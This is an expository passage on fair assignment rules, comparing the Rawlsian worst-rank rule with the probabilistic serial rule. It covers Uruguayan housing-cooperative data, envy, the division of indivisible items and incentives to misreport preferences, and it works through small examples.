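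The current rule gives more families their first choice than the Rawlsian rule does, but fewer than the probabilistic serial rule. The worst rank any family gets is always the same under the current and Rawlsian rules, but in nine cooperatives more families ended up at that rank under the current rule. In one cooperative with 26 families, for example, two families got their 13th choice under the current rule, compared with one under the Rawlsian rule.

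Demeulemeester and Pereyra also simulated families whose tastes ranged from unrelated to nearly identical. With unrelated tastes, the worst possible result was on average 29% of the way down a family's list under the Rawlsian rule and 96% under the probabilistic serial rule. With nearly identical tastes, the figures were 97% and 100%, because no rule can improve the worst result much when everybody wants the same flats.

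In large groups with random rankings, the worst rank under the Rawlsian rule grows very slowly with the size of the group. When it is impossible to give everyone one of her top k choices in a large random problem, the reason is almost always that some object is in nobody's top k. Each object has a probability of about $e^{-k}$ of being in nobody's top k. With n people and n objects, this happens to about $ne^{-k}$ objects, which falls below one once k exceeds ln n. Demeulemeester and Pereyra prove that the expected worst rank is at most about ln n + 2.8, or just under 10 for a thousand people. In their simulations, the worst rank under the probabilistic serial rule stayed close to n. Real tastes overlap more than random ones, which can raise the worst rank. In a cooperative with 28 families, the Rawlsian rule's worst rank was 8, compared with about 4 in simulations with random rankings.

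### Envy

The probabilistic serial rule is envy-free, but a rule that makes the worst rank as good as possible can't guarantee this when there are three or more people. Suppose person 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, person 2 ranks them b, a, c, and person 3 ranks them a, c, b. Everyone except person 3 ranks c last, so the rule must give it to her for certain, and she has no chance of a, her first choice. If the lottery is also efficient, person 1 gets a, person 2 gets b, and person 3 envies person 1 whatever her utilities.

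For 290 of the 408 families in the Uruguayan data, some utilities consistent with their ranking would make them prefer another family's Rawlsian lottery to their own. Demeulemeester and Pereyra report that, on average, 36% of the families in a cooperative would envy another family under any such utilities.

The same conflict arises with even-handedness. Duddy proved that with four or more people, no ordinally efficient rule is both even-handed and envy-free. His positive equality rule is envy-free for groups of three, and for larger groups it meets a weaker condition on average envy.

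Planners who divide several whole items face a similar choice. In an example from Brams and colleagues, three people divide six items.

| Person | Ranking | Division X | Division Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| B | 5, 6, 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2, 5 | 5, 6 |
| C | 3, 6, 5, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 6 | 3, 4 |

X is the only efficient division that rules out envy for all utilities that fit the rankings. In both X and Y, the worst item anyone gets is a fourth choice. In Y, C gets her first and fourth choices and the other two people get their top two items, so a planner who broke the tie by comparing what those two get would choose Y. C might then envy B, who has C's second and third choices.

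Brams and King (2005), in *Efficient Fair Division*, calculated that divisions that make the rank of the worst item as good as possible lead to envy quite often, while those that maximise the lowest Borda score do so only rarely. This is a good reason to score whole bundles rather than just their worst items. They also found that there is always an efficient division that does not make envy certain, though it may not be maximin by either measure.

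With two people the conflict is milder. In *Maximin Envy-Free Division of Indivisible Items*, Brams, Kilgour and Klamler (2015) assume that each person gets half of the items, and call a division envy-free only if neither person would envy the other under any utilities consistent with their rankings. They prove that if an envy-free division exists, some envy-free division also makes the lowest-ranked item anyone receives rank as high as possible. An envy-free division exists unless, for some odd k, both people have the same top k items. For instance, if they have the same top three, one of them gets at most one of the three and may envy the other.

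Suppose A ranks eight items from 1 to 8 and B ranks them 8, 7, 6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Item 5 is in nobody's top four, so at best the lowest-ranked item anyone receives is their fifth choice. To achieve this, A must get 3, 4 and 5, B must get 6, 7 and 8, and each then gets one of items 1 and 2. Giving 1 to A and 2 to B is envy-free, but swapping those two items isn't, because A could value item 1 more than her whole bundle.

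### Incentives to lie

A rule that protects people from bad results relies on their own reports of what is bad, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose person 1 ranks three objects a, b, c, and persons 2 and 3 both rank them b, c, a. The Rawlsian assignment gives a to person 1 and has the other two toss a coin for b and c. If person 2 claims to rank the objects b, a, c, only person 3 doesn't put c last, so person 3 gets c and person 2 gets b for certain. Given her true ranking, person 2 gains from this lie whatever her utilities. The probabilistic serial rule can also reward lies, but when rankings are strict, no lie helps a person for every set of utilities consistent with her true ranking.

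Under every rule that makes the worst rank as good as possible, people can sometimes gain by lying. If lying never helps under a rule, then swapping two neighbouring objects in a reported ranking can't change a person's chances of getting the objects ranked above those two. Otherwise, someone who cared only about the higher objects would gain either by making the swap or by undoing it. The next step of the proof uses three sets of reports.

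1. Persons 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, and person 3 ranks them a, c, b. Person 3 must get c, so she has no chance of a.
2. Person 3 switches to a, b, c. Her chance of a must still be zero, so person 1 or person 2 has a chance of it. Suppose it is person 1.
3. Person 1 switches to a, c, b. She must keep her chance of a, but she is now the only one who doesn't rank c last, so she must get c for certain.

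The last two requirements contradict each other. In *Rawlsian equity*, Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez (2026) prove a similar result for a different standard, which applies to assignments without lotteries. Under this standard, someone who prefers another person's object to her own has a valid complaint if she ranks that object lower than its owner does, because she then received a lower-ranked choice than the owner did. They prove that, in general, any rule that always avoids such complaints can reward people for lying about their preferences.

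The Rawlsian rule does limit which lies can work. If any number of people misreport only the order of their top k objects, nobody's chances of getting the objects they rank below kth change. Person 2's lie worked because she reversed her bottom two. The probabilistic serial rule, random serial dictatorship and both of Duddy's equality rules described above lack this protection.

Demeulemeester and Pereyra know of no family that has manipulated the current rule, and they think families would find it very difficult to gain by doing so with the information they have. But one lie is easy to guess. If everyone knows a flat is unpopular, a family that would live there reluctantly can rank it last. If every family does this, the flat becomes everyone's last choice, and the Rawlsian rule gives them all the same chance of having to take it.
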